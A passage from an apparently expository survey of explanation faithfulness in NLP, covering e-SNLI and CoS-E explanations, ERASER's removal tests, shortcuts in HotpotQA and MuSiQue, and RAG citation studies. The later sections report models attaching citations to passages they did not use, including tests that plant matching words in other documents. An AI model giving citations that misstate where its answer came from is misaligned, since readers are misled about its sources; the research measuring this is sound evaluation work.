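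Camburu and colleagues had also tried both orders. When their system chose the label first and then explained it, 84.0 percent of the labels were right. They checked the explanations by hand for a sample of correctly labelled pairs and judged about 35 percent correct. They then built a pipeline in which one model wrote the explanation and another chose the label from the explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to 81.7 percent, but about 64 percent of the explanations were correct. The order may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the researchers had selected the label-first system purely for its label accuracy, and the best pipeline had an extra mechanism for focusing on particular words in the input. Without it, only about half of the pipeline's explanations were correct.

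The pipeline lost little accuracy because e-SNLI explanations usually reveal the label. A classifier given only the human explanations predicted the right label for 96.8 percent of the pairs. Camburu and colleagues note that this is a feature of their dataset, and that the same explanation can in principle justify different labels. For example, "A woman is a person" can explain why one sentence follows from another or why it contradicts it.

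ECQA is a later collection of new human explanations for the CommonsenseQA questions. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) describes a pilot study in which people compared ECQA with CoS-E on 120 questions. They found useful background knowledge in 85.8 percent of the ECQA explanations and 30.0 percent of the CoS-E ones. But the ECQA explanations, like those in CoS-E, often gave away the answer.

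Narang and colleagues showed with WT5 that a single model can write both the answer and the explanation. They trained T5, a model that turns one text into another, to write an answer followed by an explanation when its input began with the word "explain", and only the answer otherwise. WT5 is therefore a joint model (I→OR). When asked what you can use to store a book while travelling, it answered "backpack" and added "books are often found in backpacks".

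Raters accepted 30 percent of WT5's explanations for CoS-E questions, almost twice the share they accepted of the human explanations it had learned from. Narang and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of CoS-E. They also calculated BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text. WT5's explanations scored 5.17 against those in CoS-E, while explanations the researchers wrote themselves scored 0.51. A high BLEU score here mostly means that a system has learned to write like the workers who wrote the CoS-E explanations.

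With only 100 of the CoS-E explanations for training, WT5 wrote explanations about as good as those it wrote after training on the full set. It needed far more data to learn to copy the right passages from a document. On MultiRC, it did reasonably well with 10,000 marked examples but scored zero with fewer. Narang and colleagues suggest that producing several extracts requires more training than producing a single explanation. T5 had also learned to write ordinary sentences before it saw any explanations, which probably helped.

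### Explanations on request

Larger language models can write explanations from an instruction or a few examples in a prompt, without training on CoS-E or similar collections. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) compares explanations that GPT-3 wrote this way with those of crowd workers in three collections. For questions from CoS-E, the weakest of the three, people often preferred GPT-3's explanation or considered it equally good. They strongly preferred the human explanations for ECQA and e-SNLI, though GPT-3 was competitive in 47.3 and 36.4 percent of cases respectively. GPT-3 wrote better explanations when the examples in its prompt came from the researchers instead of crowd workers.

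*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) replaced the training set with seven examples per task. A model with 20 billion parameters reads these examples and writes a separate explanation for each answer choice, and a smaller model then compares the choices. CAGE wrote only one explanation per question. Wang and colleagues argue that a model writing a single explanation often settles the answer, so the second model only has to recover it from the text. Their design assumes that a model will struggle to find correct knowledge that supports a wrong choice.

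*Situated Natural Language Explanations* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reuses CAGE's "because" in prompts for several models, adding it to CoS-E questions and answers along with a description of the reader. One question gives an arithmetic problem about apples falling from a tree and asks what it is an example of. For a busy reader, ChatGPT explained the answer "math problem" with "it involves counting and determining the new quantity of apples". For a reader who wanted detail, it described subtracting 3 from 10. The larger models adapted to almost all such prompts, while the smaller ones adapted to only a few. Zhu and colleagues measured this with automatic scores, so their results don't show whether readers preferred the adapted versions.

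Other tests suggest that adapting an explanation to its reader remained difficult. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for readers at three levels of education, from elementary to graduate school. People judged that its explanations suited the intended level 50 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for explanations that laypeople had selected. These explanations cover facts and do not justify a choice among given answers, but both kinds require the writer to judge what the reader already knows.

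*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 explanations written by people and six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some of them for common-sense multiple-choice questions. Evaluators first checked whether an explanation stated a choice and gave a reason for it, then whether it was grammatical, coherent, concise and appropriate, among other things. An explanation that failed on any one quality was rated bad. The models failed mainly because they wrote too much, and only rarely because of poor word choice or badly connected sentences. CAGE could hardly have made that mistake, because its explanations were limited to 20 tokens.

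Ratings can be very high when the task is narrow. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) includes an audit of the explanations that language models gave for their verdicts as automated judges. Up to 98 percent of the explanations from GPT-4o and QwQ, a reasoning model, were of high quality, compared with 80 to 86 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model whose explanations were often too general or did not match its verdict. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) reports that 70.8 percent of model-written explanations showed more than moderate agreement with human ones, compared with 71.6 percent for a group that included human explanations a model had improved. None of these models is among the newest, and the studies use different standards, so the percentages don't establish a trend, but they make it unlikely that poor writing is still the main weakness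 of generated explanations. However, as *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues, an explanation can be better than a crowd worker's and still not reveal what led to the answer.

Models can now also supply the examples that other models learn from. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put explanations from different sources into the prompts of four models and measured the effect on the models' answers to new questions. Adding explanations often led to more correct answers on classification tasks, including ECQA and e-SNLI. Explanations by another language model were competitive with human ones. A model's own explanations were less dependable, and their benefit varied more with which ones the researchers selected.

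All of these explanations justified the right answer, as in CoS-E, even when the model had originally answered wrongly. Dhaini and colleagues also tested a model's explanations of its wrong answers unchanged, and these helped less on average. They then paired each example with an explanation from a different question. The models were somewhat robust to this, which suggests that part of the benefit may come from having explanations in the prompt, whatever their content.

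## Did the answer depend on the sentences that were picked out?

The direct way to find out is to remove the selected sentences and see whether the model still gives the same answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this into two tests. It also collects the seven datasets with human markings from which Lakhotia and colleagues took their five tasks.

Both tests use the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to an answer. If x is the full text, r is the selected part, and m is the model's confidence in the answer it gave on the full text, then

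comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence falls when the selected text is removed, and sufficiency measures how much it falls when the model is given only that text. A good selection therefore has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

Suppose a model reads a passage about a ferry company and answers "yes" to the question "Can passengers take a car on the night ferry?" It selects two sentences, "The night ferry is the same ship as the day ferry" and "The day ferry has room for 60 cars."

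| What the model reads | Confidence in "yes" |
|---|---|
| Full passage | 0.92 |
| Passage without the two selected sentences | 0.35 |
| Only the two selected sentences | 0.88 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Without the two sentences, the model would switch to "no", and with only those two, its confidence is almost unchanged.

Neither score is much use without the other. Many ferries carry cars, so a different model might be 88 percent sure of "yes" after reading only the question. Almost any two sentences could then have a sufficiency of about 0.04. In the example, the fall to 0.35 makes it unlikely that the model relied on the question alone.

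Comprehensiveness can mislead when the passage repeats a fact. Suppose the passage also tells drivers booked on the night ferry, near the end, to queue in lane 3. The model can now work out the answer without the two selected sentences, so removing them lowers its confidence only to 0.90. Comprehensiveness is 0.02, and the two sentences look unused even if the model relied on them when it had the whole passage. The sentence about lane 3 looks unused too, because removing it alone makes just as little difference. Confidence falls much only when all three are removed. The low score correctly indicates that the selection omits some of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the selected sentences played no part. Jacovi and Goldberg's third assumption, that parts of the input contribute independently, is false here.

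Human markings are often incomplete too. DeYoung and colleagues point out that people usually mark enough text to justify an answer, but not all the text that would justify it. The researchers therefore collected new markings of all the evidence for part of the BoolQ test set and for some other datasets.

### Results on BoolQ and MultiRC

DeYoung and colleagues applied the two tests to models that read the whole text, and used three methods to rank its words by importance. The attention method uses the weights a model gives to words when it combines them. The gradient method calculates how much a tiny change in a word's representation would alter the output. LIME gives the model many altered versions of the text and fits a simpler model to its predictions.

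For each ranking, the researchers calculated both scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words and averaged the results. They also used random rankings for comparison. In the table, agreement with people is a score from 0 to 1 that is high if the words people marked are near the top of the ranking.

| Dataset | Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
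|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.525 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| BoolQ | Gradient | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.073 | 0.028 | −0.154 |
| BoolQ | Random | 0.074 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| MultiRC | Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| MultiRC | Gradient | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| MultiRC | Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

On both datasets, attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods. The difference is clearest on MultiRC, where removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.213, while removing attention's top words lowered it by 0.036, hardly more than removing random words. LIME's negative sufficiency scores mean that the model was more confident after reading only LIME's top words than after reading the whole passage.

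The BoolQ results deserve less weight. The passages average 3,583 tokens, too long for BERT, so the researchers used an older type of word representation. The resulting model scored an F1 of only 0.471, about what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. Random words had a sufficiency of 0.005, which would look excellent on its own, but a model that stays just as confident when it reads only random words is probably not getting its answer from the passage.

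LIME also has an advantage in these tests because it finds important words by the same kind of experiment that the tests use to score them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared LIME and other methods with a random search that was allowed the same amount of computation. The only method that consistently beat the random search was one the paper introduced, which was designed to search for high-scoring selections.

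These figures are for ranked words. For systems that select whole sentences, DeYoung and colleagues report only agreement with people, because they considered these systems faithful by construction: a second model receives only the selected sentences. The 2018 HotpotQA baseline has no such guarantee.

Later language models can name the important words themselves. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, hid the words models named and checked whether the models changed their answers. In one example from e-SNLI, "Two racers race on motorcycles" contradicts "Two people are racing cars." Hiding "motorcycles" and "cars" removes the contradiction, so a model that relied on those words should change its label. By this test, the words models named were less faithful than those identified using attention and gradients.

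Some models were so poor at these classification tasks that they gave nearly every example the same label. Hiding words could hardly change such a model's answer, whichever words it had named. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that this is why some earlier studies of faithfulness were inconclusive. The same difficulty applies to question answering.

### Is it fair to test a model on text with gaps?

A model trained on complete passages may never have encountered one with sentences missing. If its confidence falls when sentences are removed, the cause could be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues cite many papers that raise this concern, but they do not accept it in this form. They argue that the cause is not in doubt for a particular trained model, because removing part of the input changed its prediction.

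Hase and colleagues' own objection is that the result can depend on accidents of training. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge whether single words are positive or negative, using a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, they replace it with a marker that means "hidden" and compare the model's outputs before and after. The marker was never in the training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random weights it started with and on technical settings. Two models that learned the same things from the same dictionary could therefore have different importance scores. Hase and colleagues argue that such scores often don't reflect what a model learned, although people expect them to.

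Hase and colleagues propose training models on incomplete texts as well. For each training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words and has the same correct answer. Across six datasets, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average, and the models became much more robust to missing words. They do not claim that this removes every effect of the starting weights.

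Retraining also means that the test measures the retrained model, which doesn't help explain a model already in use. The random copies keep the original answer even when the evidence for it is gone. This may teach a model to answer without evidence, which is one of the behaviors a comprehensiveness test should detect.

Retraining a model after removing the supposedly important words avoids testing it on unfamiliar input, but this can only assess a large set of explanations together. A separate model trained to judge incomplete texts can assess a single explanation, but may not reflect what the original model relied on. Some researchers instead average the original model's predictions over many plausible replacements for the missing words.

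A simpler check is to remove a similar amount of unmarked text. If gaps alone confused the model, this would also lower its accuracy. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *REALHOP* with three recent language models on HotpotQA. The models answered 81.2 percent of the questions correctly with the full text and 81.5 percent with unmarked text removed. Gaps alone seem to do little harm to models like these. The control does not cover every problem, since removing a marked sentence may leave a "he" or "the band" in the next sentence with nothing to refer to.

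### Answering without the marked chain

A reader can guess the answer to the question about "Apple" without the three marked sentences about Mother Love Bone. From the paragraph about "Return to Olympus" alone, the reader learns that Andrew Wood, singer of Malfunkshun and later of Mother Love Bone, died in 1990. This doesn't establish that he died just before "Apple" came out. But the question is about a dead member of Mother Love Bone who had been in another band, and the paragraph mentions only one such person, so Malfunkshun is the obvious guess.

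Researchers found several kinds of shortcut soon after HotpotQA appeared, as Tao and colleagues recount. In 2019, Min and colleagues showed that a single step can be enough to answer questions that combine two facts. The same year, Jiang and Bansal studied shortcuts based on matching words, using misleading documents that leave the right answer unchanged. For the "Apple" question, such a document might describe an invented singer who moved from one band to another and died just before an album came out. A model that follows the chain through Mother Love Bone can still reach the right answer, but one that matches phrases to the question may name the wrong band.

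In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues proposed a measure of what they call disconnected reasoning. They split the supporting facts into parts, give the model each part in a separate run, and combine the predictions. For the "Apple" question, the model might read sentences 1 and 2 in one run and sentences 4, 6 and 7 in another. If the combined predictions are right, the model did not have to connect the facts, because no run included them all.

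*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) gives an idea of how common shortcuts are. Meng and colleagues wanted questions that require every document. They started with 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2,417 from MuSiQue, a later dataset whose creators tried to filter out shortcuts. They discarded every question that their models could answer with at least one necessary document missing, which left 1,312. The models had therefore not needed all the documents for about 62 percent of the original questions, though some of those answers may have come from memory rather than from the remaining documents.

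Ordinary scores do not reveal this problem because they only count right answers on complete texts. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, trained a small model on questions with complete evidence, then gave it texts that lacked a necessary fact. It never declined to answer, yet it had the best ordinary answer scores of the four models they compared. Another model, whose training included incomplete texts, declined 93.4 percent of the time when the evidence was insufficient. This difference is partly expected, because the first model's training included no examples of declining.

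Scoring the supporting sentences doesn't show whether the answer depended on them either. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) argues that existing systems did not explicitly link their answers to their explanations, and that the usual scores could not detect this. HotpotQA's joint F1 is lower if either the answer or the selection of sentences is wrong, but a system can get both right independently, as the crude band-name model does on the "Apple" question.

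The paper's remedy is a hierarchical network, an extra term in the training loss and two new scores. In a user study, the new models helped people judge whether an answer was correct, and the new scores matched users' experience better than F1 did. This is evidence of usefulness, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, usefulness does not establish faithfulness.

### Removing marked facts from current benchmarks

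Tao and colleagues used the markings to decide what to remove. They took 300 questions from HotpotQA, 300 from 2WikiMultiHopQA (a similar dataset) and 790 from MuSiQue, and removed one support at a time. In HotpotQA, a support is all the marked sentences from one article, so for the "Apple" question it would be either sentences 1 and 2 or sentences 4, 6 and 7.

Their main measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate, covers only questions that a model answers correctly with the full text. For each question, they calculate the share of supports whose removal makes the model lose the right answer, then average these shares. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly and each has two supports. Removing either support makes it miss the first question, removing one support but not the other makes it miss the second, and removing either one leaves its third answer correct. The rate is then (1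 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 50 percent.

The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, in percent. The last two rows are for datasets with added false chains, which lead to a wrong answer.

| Dataset | Behavioral Necessity Rate | Correct, full text | Correct, unmarked text removed | Correct, one support removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
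| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The marked sentences matter, because removing them makes far more correct answers wrong than removing other text does. But on HotpotQA, the answer stayed correct about five times out of six when the marked sentences were removed. Even with false chains in the text, it stayed correct more than half the time.

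A model can keep its answer without the marked sentences because it remembers the answer, because unmarked text also contains the evidence, or because a superficial cue gives it away. To prevent this, Tao and colleagues rewrote MuSiQue questions and the facts they depend on. They gave the people and things invented names, spread some facts over several sentences, and added competing chains of facts. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript on display at the Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote another on display at the West Museum. A question about the son's manuscript now has two possible museums, and a model can tell which is correct only from the sentence about who wrote which manuscript.

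On 73 of these questions, the researchers added the changes one at a time. The rate rose from 23.3 percent for the original questions to 57.9 percent after they rewrote the facts with invented names. Accuracy on the full text fell only from 94.9 to 93.0 percent. This suggests that many of the original answers had come from memory, although spreading out the facts may also have contributed to the increase.

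The models probably didn't rely on memory in the 42 percent of removals that still made no difference, because the people and places in the answers were invented. If a text has only one suitable museum, a model can name it without knowing who wrote what. When the researchers added all their competing chains, the share of removals that made a difference rose to 91.3 percent. Across all 790 questions, that share rose from 27.4 percent in the original versions to 94.4 percent in the rewritten ones. The models still answered 68.5 to 83.5 percent correctly with the full text.

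A low rate does not prove that a model ignored the marked sentences. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether an answer survives a removal, not whether the model used the fact internally. A model may use the marked chain when it is there and answer from memory when it isn't, just as the ferry model could fall back on lane 3. Chance also has some effect, since most of the results come from a single run. On MuSiQue, the models lost 2 to 4 percent of their correct answers when the researchers removed only unmarked text.

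### Do models use the bridging passage?

Many two-hop questions ask for a fact about something that they describe but do not name. An example from Meng and colleagues asks which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film "Kiss and Tell". One document identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, the bridge entity, and the other states that she became chief of protocol. Several studies from 2026 compare how much models depend on each document.

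Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, tested three fairly small models on two-hop MuSiQue questions. They measured the margin, the difference between the log probabilities of the supported answer and a competing one. First they removed each passage from the text. Then they left the text intact and weakened only each passage's direct influence when the model chooses its answer. The table shows how far the margin fell. In the last two columns, the fall is relative to the fall from weakening an irrelevant passage's influence.

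| Model | Bridging passage removed | Final-fact passage removed | Direct influence of bridging passage weakened | Direct influence of final-fact passage weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.98 | 5.82 | 0.09 | 4.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.27 | 5.46 | 0.14 | 3.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.07 | 4.50 | 0.43 | 3.42 |

The final fact mattered far more in both tests. For Mistral, removing the bridging passage made the supported answer about 3.6 times less likely relative to its competitor, while removing the final fact made it about 235 times less likely.

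The two tests gave different results for the bridging passage, however. Removing it lowered the margin in all three models, but weakening its direct influence had almost no effect in two of them. Those models may have already incorporated its information while processing the rest of the text, before choosing an answer. If so, a test of direct influence alone would make a passage look unused when the model had used it earlier.

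The answer often stays the same even when the margin shrinks. Weakening the evidence changed the models' chosen token in only 8 to 12 percent of cases. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that answers often stay the same when evidence is removed, and it is a reason to measure confidence as well as correctness.

Meng and colleagues also asked models about each step separately. For the example above, the first sub-question would ask who portrayed Corliss Archer, and the second would ask which government position Shirley Temple held. Among the full questions that Gemma-3-27B answered correctly, it failed the first sub-question but passed the second in 7 percent of cases when everything was in English. When the documents differed in language from the question or from each other, the figure was 12 percent for English questions, 25 percent for Arabic and 33 percent for Chinese. Arabic and Chinese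 questions led to more answers in the wrong language, which may account for some of the failures.

The model had still used the bridging document in these cases. When the researchers erased parts of the text and measured the effect on the right answer, this document accounted for at least a third of the combined effect of the two documents. Some effect was to be expected, because they had already discarded the questions their models could answer without this document. The model also did worse when they inserted other documents on similar topics, which is stronger evidence. It apparently relied on the bridging document even though it could not name Shirley Temple, or her equivalent in other questions, when asked directly.

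The reverse also happened. In 14 percent of the English questions that Gemma answered wrongly, it had answered both sub-questions correctly. It knew both facts but did not combine them. A list of supporting sentences would look equally good whether or not the model had combined the facts.

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) provides some evidence that models need both facts. Its experiments vary where the two facts appear in a long input. Qwen2.5-14B scored 35.67 percent on MuSiQue when both facts were in the most favourable part of the input, but only 27.66 to 30.12 percent when they were in two different parts. If one fact had usually been enough, putting it in a good position should have kept the score closer to 35 percent. The paper calls this a "weakest link" effect, in which the whole chain of reasoning fails if the model misses the second fact.

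### What human markings can say about a model

Human markings show where a text contains enough evidence for an answer, and a reader can check that evidence without knowing anything about the model. Tao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a marked fact can be necessary. It is conceptually necessary if the answer can't be worked out from the rest of the text, and behaviourally necessary if the model no longer gives the answer when the fact is removed. A careful reader can judge conceptual necessity from the text alone, but establishing behavioural necessity takes an experiment on the model.

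Selecting the same sentences as people does not show that a system used them to answer the question. Nor does a mismatch show that it ignored the sentences it selected. If a person marks the two sentences about the ferry's car deck and a model selects the one about lane 3, the model scores zero for agreement, although it may have relied on that sentence.

Researchers can learn about a model from the marked sentences when they use them to decide what to change in its input. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the model needed those sentences if it could have reached the answer without them. In the rewritten MuSiQue questions, only about 6 percent of removals left the answer intact, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model needed the marked facts. In HotpotQA, about 83 percent of removals left the answer intact, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model needed the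 supporting sentences, even if it listed them perfectly.

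## Do the citations of current language models name the sources they used?

Language models now often explain their answers with citations, which work much like HotpotQA's supporting sentences. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages related to a question, and the model reads them, writes an answer and puts the number of a passage after each sentence. Readers can check the sentence against that passage, and many will also assume that the sentence came from it. Whether it did is a question of faithfulness.

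### Scoring citations by support

The usual citation scores test only whether the cited passages support the sentence that cites them. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced these scores with ALCE, a benchmark of about 3,000 questions. A system answers each question and can cite up to three 100-word passages per sentence. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then checks the citations.

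Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited passages together fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant. If a sentence has full support, a citation counts as irrelevant when its passage does not support the sentence on its own and the other cited passages together do.

Suppose a model answers the question about "Apple" with one sentence, "Andrew Wood, who died just before the release of 'Apple', had sung in Malfunkshun." It cites three paragraphs, on "Return to Olympus", Mother Love Bone and another Seattle band. The first two together support the sentence, so recall is 1. Neither is enough alone, so both are relevant, but the third adds nothing, so precision is 2/3.

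On ASQA, one of ALCE's three datasets, ChatGPT's citation recall was 73.6 percent and its precision was 72.5 percent. On ELI5, a set of mostly "how" and "why" questions from an internet forum, about half of the answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support. Researchers still use these scores, for example in *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025).

A citation can support a sentence and still be a poor choice. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a sentence about inertia that cites a science fiction film script, when a physics book would be more credible. They had people read all the retrieved passages and rate citations from 1 to 5, then built an automatic score to imitate these ratings. Its correlation with the human ratings of single sentences was 0.731, compared with about 0.42 for ALCE's approach. GPT-4o scored 0.949 on this measure, which runs from 0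 to 1, for the sentences it gave citations for.

CiteEval does not test where an answer came from either. Its raters attributed 87.0 percent of sentences to the retrieved passages and only 3.1 percent to the model's own knowledge, but they counted a fact as the model's own only if it was missing from the passages, the question and the earlier part of the answer. "Berlin" would count as retrieved whenever a passage contained it, even if the model had not used that passage.

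Newer models can quote their sources accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash backed about 98 to 100 percent of their clinical claims with quotes that passed a check for exact wording. The much weaker GPT-4.1 mini did so for 34 to 63 percent, depending on how close the quote had to be to the claim. As with FiD-Ex's markers, an exact quote can still accompany a claim it doesn't support.

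Recent models also do badly on some tests of support. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a "citation faithfulness" of 0.417 on scientific questions, although its answers were the most relevant of those compared. A system with extra steps for correcting citations scored 0.758. The paper concludes that GPT-5.5 answered mostly from what it had learned in training. That is plausible, but "faithfulness" here means support, so a model can also score low by misreading a passage it used.

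### Planting words in other documents

One of ALCE's experiments shows that a passage can support a sentence that the model did not take from it. ChatGPT answered the ASQA questions without receiving any passages, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as accurate as when ChatGPT was given passages, and the attached passages fully supported 26.7 percent of the sentences.

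When a model receives the passages before it answers, researchers have to change them to find out how it chooses its citations. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. In its standard procedure, the model predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them.

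In one experiment, Command R+ answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved documents for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and ran the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so a model that cites documents for their content has no reason to cite that document.

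The old phrase reappeared in 63 to 70 percent of the new answers. In these cases, the model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time when that document was chosen at random (116 of 936 cases), 57 percent when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 percent of citations, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. The 57 percent is how often the model cited a document with a planted phrase, not the share of citations that are unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have added the altered document and kept the original citation. Some of the citations might also have appeared without the planted phrase, which the researchers did not check.

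### The Joker question

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added the missing check. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has only 7 billion parameters. It had to answer from five numbered passages and end each sentence with exactly one citation, so a new citation had to replace the old one.

One question was "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?" The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article on Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers copied four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

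To measure what the planted words caused, the researchers compared two rates:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

The table uses the questions from Natural Questions (NQ) to show why the second rate matters. In the first two rows, a citation counts only if it belongs to the sentence that the words came from, while in the last row a citation anywhere in the answer counts.

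| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited in the original answer | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Taken from a different question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |

In the first row, the researchers knew in advance that the citation rate without the four planted words would be zero. Deleting the words restores the original input, and the model always chooses the most probable next token, so it writes the original answer again, which did not cite the passage for this sentence. In the second row, the researchers had also swapped in a foreign passage, so they had to run the models again without the words. Across all models and datasets, the models cited the foreign passage in only 17 of these 7,625 runs.

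The raw rate in the last row is misleading as a measure of post-rationalization. The model cited the altered passage in 58 of 69 cases, or 84 percent, but the researchers had chosen these passages because the original answer cited them. The rate without the planted words is therefore 100 percent, and planting lowered it. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence the words came from, planting did have an effect, of 10.6 to 19.7 points depending on the dataset. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55 percent also comes from documents that the model had cited for something else, but they tried to count only citations for the planted phrase, so the missing check may not have mattered much there.

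Khan and Bhuyan's main test uses the first kind of passage, because a working system constantly has relevant passages that it doesn't cite. The next table shows the effect of planting in this test, in percentage points, for Qwen and three models that other researchers made by training Qwen further.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (real Google searches) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
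| QAMPARI (questions with lists as answers) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (questions on Wikipedia passages) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (questions on web passages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The effect is much smaller for all four models on RAGTruth, which has web passages and longer answers. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences is responsible. A rate measured on one dataset is therefore a poor estimate of a model's rate in general.

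Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but they measured how often a citation moves when someone plants matching words. In the Joker case, the model may well have taken its answer from passage 1 both times and only attached the wrong number the second time. Conversely, a model that learned the answer in training could keep citing passage 1 without having used it. The test shows one part of post-rationalization, that matching words can attract a citation, but not the other part, that the answer came from memory.

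The researchers also acknowledge that a model whose citation moves to passage 4 might be following its instructions. They told it to use only the passages, and after planting, passage 4 does contain the words of the answer. This explanation is weak for the Joker question, since "Heath Ledger plays the" breaks off before it names a role, but nobody has checked by hand how many of the other cases it fits. The planted words were also always at the end of the passage, where a model may detect them more easily.

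### Rewarding right answers

The other three models in the table learned to search and answer through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Their reward came mainly from matching the correct answer, though R-Search also received some for its search steps, and no part of the reward depended on the citations.

This training barely changed the effect of planting. Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from Qwen by less than 5 points on every dataset, and chance could explain all of these differences. R-Search was higher on all four datasets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, but it can't rule out a small improvement.

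Khan and Bhuyan gave all the models the same passages and did not let them search, to make the comparison fair. But the three trained models normally search in several steps and use a different format, and the result might be different if the models could search for their own evidence. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 percent of the NQ questions, compared with 30 percent for Qwen, so the two models' rates come from partly different questions.

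Command R+, the largest model in either planting test, is from 2024. Neither test covers the leading models of 2026. Those models quote better, but that doesn't show how they would respond to planted words.

### What triggers a citation inside a model?

Another approach is to examine a model's internal calculations, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) does for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers gave the model one short document and one question, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?" They told it to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They ran each question twice, once with the right document and once with a similar sentence about something else.

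They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's tendency to produce an opening bracket, which starts a citation, rather than a full stop. Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Those values apparently already reflected whether the same name also occurred in the document.

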